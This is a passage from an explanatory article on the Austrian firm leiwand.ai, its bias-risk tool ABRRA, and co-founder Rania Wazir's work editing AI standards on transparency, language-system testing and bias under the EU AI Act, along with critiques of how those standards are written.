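The project brought Wazir together with Gertraud Leimüller, the founder of winnovation, which advises organisations on open innovation, or developing products with people from outside the organisation. Leimüller has a doctorate from the University of Vienna and a master's degree in public administration from Harvard. They founded leiwand.ai in January 2022, with Leimüller as managing director and Wazir as chief technology officer; "leiwand" is Viennese slang for "great". Wazir told MOSTLY AI that they had realised that building a trustworthy system requires an understanding of organisations and social effects as well as technical expertise. She considers it just as important that they worked well together.

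In April 2025 the company's website, *We Make AI Trustworthy*, listed a team of nine, including several social scientists and the data scientists Thomas Treml and Sarah Cepeda, who had both worked on the FRA study. The company sells advice and support to organisations that build or use AI. It assesses the effects of their systems, checks how well the systems work for different groups of users, and prepares them for the requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

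The company describes two such checks in *AI Tech & Solutions*, both for partners in fAIr by design. Intact uses an algorithm to find anomalies in audits. leiwand.ai built an open-source version of the algorithm and tested that version for bias on data representative of food safety audits. rotable matches trainee doctors with training posts in hospitals, and gave leiwand.ai access to its code and data. Its algorithm is a fixed mathematical formula, so the review focused on the choices behind the formula. The company does not say what either check found, so the descriptions show what services it offers but not how well they work. The FRA study is stronger evidence of the founders' expertise, because a public agency commissioned it and published the methods, the error rates and the failures.

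Public money pays for much of the company's research. The Vienna Business Agency and the Vienna Science and Technology Fund gave it a grant to write a guide for organisations of all sizes. leiwand.ai announced the work in *Roadmap to Trustworthy AI*, where it conceded that active market demand for trustworthy AI was still far off. The company is also a partner in AI Trust Monitor, which runs from 2024 to 2027. According to FFG, the project tests ways for professions such as teaching and journalism to assess AI for themselves. Leimüller still headed both companies in March 2026. In a lecture that month, *Vertrauenswürdige Technologie und der Mensch*, she argued that trust in AI is falling even as use grows, particularly in developed countries.

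### The Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar

In June 2024, the company and TU Wien began developing the Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar (ABRRA), the company's first technology of its own. It is meant to estimate an AI system's bias risks before anyone tests the system. Experts collect and label AI incidents, which are known cases where a system put people at a disadvantage. The software uses statistics, a language model and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) to find incidents involving systems similar to the planned one. For example, an employer that wanted to buy software for screening job applicants could learn which groups similar programs had treated badly and test for that first. The company also expects ABRRA to help with the fundamental rights impact assessments that the AI Act requires for some high-risk systems.

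On its project page, *ABRRA*, leiwand.ai calls the tool the first of its kind and promises a database of thousands of incidents. Public collections of AI incidents already existed, so the new parts are the focus on bias and the attempt to predict risks for a new system. The database will probably share a weakness with the crime records in the FRA simulation, because it can contain only cases that someone noticed and made public. A type of system with few known incidents may be safe, or nobody may have examined it closely.

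Two FFG records give 30 November 2025 as the project's end date but differ on whether it has ended. FFG's *ABRRA*, dated 31 May 2026, lists the project as "completed", while the record dated 25 August 2026 lists it as ongoing. Only the May record has a summary of a final report, which makes completion more likely. The summary describes a finished database that meets the "highest" requirements for data quality and agreement between labellers, but it gives no figures and reads like the project's own account. The original plan was for a working prototype, but the summary mentions only the database as the basis for an early-warning tool. In April 2025 the company expected ABRRA to arrive in 2026.

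## Writing AI standards in Austria, Europe and internationally

Wazir had been working on AI standards for almost three years when she co-founded leiwand.ai. According to her 2022 CV, she joined the AI committee of Austrian Standards, the national standards body, in March 2019 and became its vice-chair in March 2021. In May 2020 she became an Austrian delegate to the working group on trustworthiness in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee that writes international AI standards. Since May 2021 she has also been a delegate to JTC 21, the equivalent European committee of CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission dates JTC 21's founding to June 2021, so she was involved from the start.

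In November 2025, her company profile, *Rania Wazir, PhD*, still listed her as a delegate to both committees and as project editor of two ISO/IEC documents. She also sits on the Austrian UNESCO Commission's advisory committee on the ethics of AI. On her StandICT.eu fellowship page, she mentions attending plenary meetings as head of delegation but does not say when or for which committee. The vice-chair post appears on neither page, so she may no longer hold it.

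StandICT.eu is an EU-backed programme that pays experts to work on standards. Rania Wazir's page there lists three projects: one on evaluating language systems, one on data quality and bias under the AI Act, and one on managing bias. The European Commission puts the programme's total support at more than €7 million for over 900 experts. Without such grants, experts usually pay for their own travel to meetings.

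### Delegates, editors and legal effect

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body. Each country's "mirror committee" agrees on a national position, which the head of delegation presents at plenary meetings and may not depart from. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory explains in *Bias baked in* that experts draft the standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers. Wazir can therefore argue for her own wording in a working group, but the Austrian committee decides Austria's vote on the finished draft.

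A project editor is responsible for the text of one document, proposes an answer to every comment on a draft, and circulates a revised version. Members who disagree can ask the group to reconsider, and the group settles these requests in meetings. One JTC 21 draft, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments, and the group set aside five days in London for the disputed ones, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Small changes in wording can matter a great deal, because "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "should" only a recommendation.

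Most standards are voluntary and have no special legal effect. The AI Act gives some of them legal effect because it sets out what high-risk systems must achieve but leaves the methods open. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the methods in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. JTC 21 writes the drafts, and the national bodies collect public comments and vote. Once a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it matches the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect as a harmonised standard.

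From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. An annex lists which clauses cover which requirements. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants could follow a cited standard on bias and use its records as evidence. An authority could still challenge the software but would have to show that it breaks the law. A company that didn't follow the standard would have to develop and defend its own proof of compliance.

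### ISO/IEC 12792: what to disclose, and to whom

The first document Wazir edited was ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, which came from the working group she had joined in 2020. The international vote on the draft ran from April to July 2024, and ISO/IEC published the document in November 2025. JTC 21 took part in the work, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as a European standard.

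The document defines transparency as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about a system. It sorts this information into four levels. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Level | What the taxonomy covers | Example: software that screens job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs | Which applicants it could put at a disadvantage |
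| System | Purpose, capabilities, limits, uses to avoid, risk and quality management, testing | It ranks applications, and employers should not use it to reject people automatically |
| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, how developers built it, computing costs | It uses qualifications and work history |
| Dataset | Origin, properties, preparation, known biases, maintenance | Past hiring decisions at one firm, mostly about men |

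A customer wants to know whether an AI system suits its purpose, while an auditor wants to check whether it meets the rules. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that too much information can be as bad as none, so developers should choose what to disclose to whom. Details about a dataset should go to the developers who use it and to auditors. Consumers mainly need to know that an audit took place or that the information reached the people who needed it.

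She also distinguishes transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. Transparency covers how the whole system came about, what it is for, and how it and its surroundings affect each other. Explainability means being able to say which factors led to a particular output and how the system combined them. For a principle in physics, she says, transparency would mean disclosing the experiments and background research that led to it, while explainability would mean writing down the formula and deriving a result from it. She called this distinction oversimplified and warned that some explainability experts would disagree with it.

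Fairness goes further than either, because someone has to decide what is wrong with a system and try to fix it. Wazir thinks fairness also requires explainability in fields such as hiring and medicine, since people need to know how a decision about their career or health was made. Explanations also help with testing, as they did in the FRA study.

Companies have reasons to disclose less than the taxonomy covers. Wazir mentioned trade secrets, the effort involved, and the embarrassment of admitting they lack proper risk or quality management. She put part of the blame on the public, saying that if the law does not require disclosure, "we shouldn't be surprised that they cut the costs". The published standard has a section on constraints on disclosure that was not in the 2024 draft.

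The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary, and one of its stated aims is to be a basis for more specific standards. Wazir writes that it supports the transparency part of the Commission's request. It probably can't satisfy that part of the request alone, because a presumption of compliance depends on firm requirements. JTC 21 is drafting a separate standard, prEN 18229-1, with requirements for transparency, logging and human oversight.

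### ISO/IEC 23282: testing language systems

Wazir's second document as editor, ISO/IEC 23282, covers how to tell whether a language system works, a problem she knew from her work for Amnesty and FRA. It defines methods for measuring the quality of a system's results and gives guidance on choosing, applying and interpreting them. It also sets requirements for calculating the measures and for the test data.

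The choice of measure can change the verdict on a system. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are offensive. A detector that flags nothing is right about the 950 harmless comments, so its accuracy is 95%, although it is useless. Another detector flags 60 comments, 40 of them correctly. It makes 20 false alarms and misses 10 offensive comments, so its accuracy is 97%, hardly better than the useless one. Two other measures show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are offensive, here 40/60 or 67%. Recall is the share of offensive comments that the detector finds, here 40/50 or 80%. The useless detector has a recall of zero. The F1 score combines the two measures:

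F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 73%.

All four measures appear in the contents list of the draft, which the German standards body DIN published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft is more than 100 pages long and covers language tasks one at a time, including detecting insults, translating, answering questions and writing source code. Some of these tasks have no single right answer. BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, so a good translation in different words can get a low score. The draft therefore also covers evaluation by people, for example by averaging their ratings.

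Committee members had approved an earlier version, with comments, by February 2026. The document then became a Draft International Standard, and DIN collected public comments on it from 4 September to 4 November 2026. It still needs final approval. JTC 21 is handling the draft in parallel, and Wazir writes that the draft supports the Commission's request for standards on accuracy.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that no general standard can set how accurate an AI system must be, because a share of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests and that additional standards for each sector set the thresholds.

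### prEN 18283: managing bias

Wazir contributed to a third document, prEN 18283, with the support of a short StandICT.eu fellowship. She brought experience from the FRA study and fAIr by design. No published record names her as the document's project leader, and StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* names Patrick Bezombes of France as convenor.

The draft is a purely European project, written for the AI Act. It sets requirements for assessing and treating bias in data, for example when a training set contains few women. It also covers bias from design choices. For instance, a developer who optimises a system for overall accuracy may accept many errors about a small group because they barely affect the total.

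No standard can forbid every systematic difference, since a program that estimates the risk of heart disease, for example, should give older patients higher scores on average. The draft therefore covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the Act. This gives the companies that make and use a system considerable influence over what counts as a fault. The reference to the Act presumably stops them from declaring unlawful discrimination wanted, but the published scope does not specify how the standard would handle less obvious cases.

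The Commission included bias in the second of the ten areas in its request, the governance and quality of datasets. It asked for procedures to detect and address bias and "potential for proxy discrimination", which can occur when a system uses a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postcode, that is closely linked to ethnic origin. A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers data quality. Experts reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and planned to send them to the Commission by 15 June. DIN issued prEN 18283 as a draft standard in November 2026. The national bodies still have to approve it, and it will have no legal effect unless the Commission cites it.

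Developers testing for ethnic bias may need data on people's ethnic origin, which EU privacy law strictly protects. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Her case for standards

Wazir's main argument is that small companies need clear and simple guidelines. She writes on her fellowship page that they often lack the staff and money to research suitable methods themselves. In a 2024 talk, *EU AI Act and Standards*, she listed the questions that high-level regulation leaves unanswered for them: "Is this about my product?" and "What exactly has to be done?" Standards can help with the second question by specifying how to test a system, what to document and who should be responsible for each task.

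She also expects standards to help auditors and regulators, because developers will manage data and bias more systematically. Bisconti and Galisai likewise argue that without standards, every company would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have little basis for comparing them.

Wazir has a commercial interest in the subject, since leiwand.ai prepares clients for the AI Act. Her argument is still plausible, especially for companies that can't afford a consultant, but they do have to buy the standards. ISO/IEC 12792, which is 45 pages long, costs 181 Swiss francs, and the German edition of the ISO/IEC 23282 draft costs at least €229.30. Buying several standards could be a noticeable expense for a company, though a much smaller one than doing the research itself.

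### Who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory objects that the industry is writing its own rules. It identified 143 people who said online that they were involved in JTC 21 or whom others described as involved. Of these, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. A multinational can also join the national committee of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager.

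The Commission replied that industry is in the majority, but that highly technical standards need its knowledge and that civil society has more experts here than in other areas of product safety. The 55% figure is also rough, because it comes largely from LinkedIn profiles and groups small consultancies with Microsoft. A delegate from a company like leiwand.ai could easily count as industry.

The unequal resources are harder to dispute. According to a trade union presentation at a CEN-CENELEC seminar (2026), only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and the unions' formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". Anyone in a member country can comment during a public enquiry (ETUC newsletter, December 2025), but by then others have chosen the structure and most of the wording. Fellowships like Wazir's let some independent experts and small firms join earlier.

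### Can a standard settle questions of rights?

Davis and Schmidt (2025) raise a different objection in *Standardised bias?*, which would apply even if every group had an equal voice. They doubt that bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to decide how much bias is acceptable, because that is a question of values. Bias also depends so much on context that a standard may be too vague to help or too rigid to fit different systems. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" while the harm remained.

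The Commission has tried to meet this objection by supervising the work more closely. In a revised draft of its request in January 2025, it told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and limited how far they could borrow from ISO. It set this limit because risk in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. One expert said that the ISO/IEC definition could have let companies weigh human rights against profit. JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard instead.

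*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) also describes the degree of EU officials' involvement in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights, as exceptional. Their involvement gives public authorities more say, but deciding which differences between groups to tolerate remains a value judgement. A standard can require a company to state which differences it tolerates, justify the choice and test for it. Courts and legislators still have to decide whether the choice is acceptable, and the presumption of compliance makes that choice harder to challenge.

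### Speed and consensus

By late 2025 the standards were badly delayed. After the Commission urged them to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, CEN and CENELEC cut the number of stages before publication and set up a small group to finish the most delayed drafts, including those on datasets and bias. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several members of JTC 21 warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC called the measures "exceptional" and "targeted and temporary", and kept the public enquiry.

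The quality management draft did not get enough support in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, either by number of countries or by population. CEN and CENELEC had published a final version by July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The national bodies could therefore force a second look at the text, but given the quick turnaround, it is unclear how many of their objections the final version resolved.

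There is now less reason to rush the standards. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, before most of the standards were ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay gives the national bodies another year or more to debate prEN 18283, but companies also need time to apply a standard before the duties begin.

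### Her own reservations

Wazir does not expect standards to keep pace with AI. She told MOSTLY AI that developers have far more money and people, and that standards are "obviously lagging behind". She hoped that a law would push committees to keep their standards up to date. ISO/IEC 12792 was published 19 months after voting on its draft began. The contents list of ISO/IEC 23282 has no heading for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, but a chapter on systems with several components may partly cover them.

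Her other reservation is about enforcement. While the AI Act was still under negotiation, she said it was "asking only for self-assessments", with certification required only in very special circumstances. The final Act kept self-assessment for most high-risk systems, so a company can apply a standard, judge its own results and put the system on the market without an outside check. Wazir expected some pressure to come instead from rules on reporting social and environmental effects, the risk of lawsuits, and civil society groups that publicise failures.
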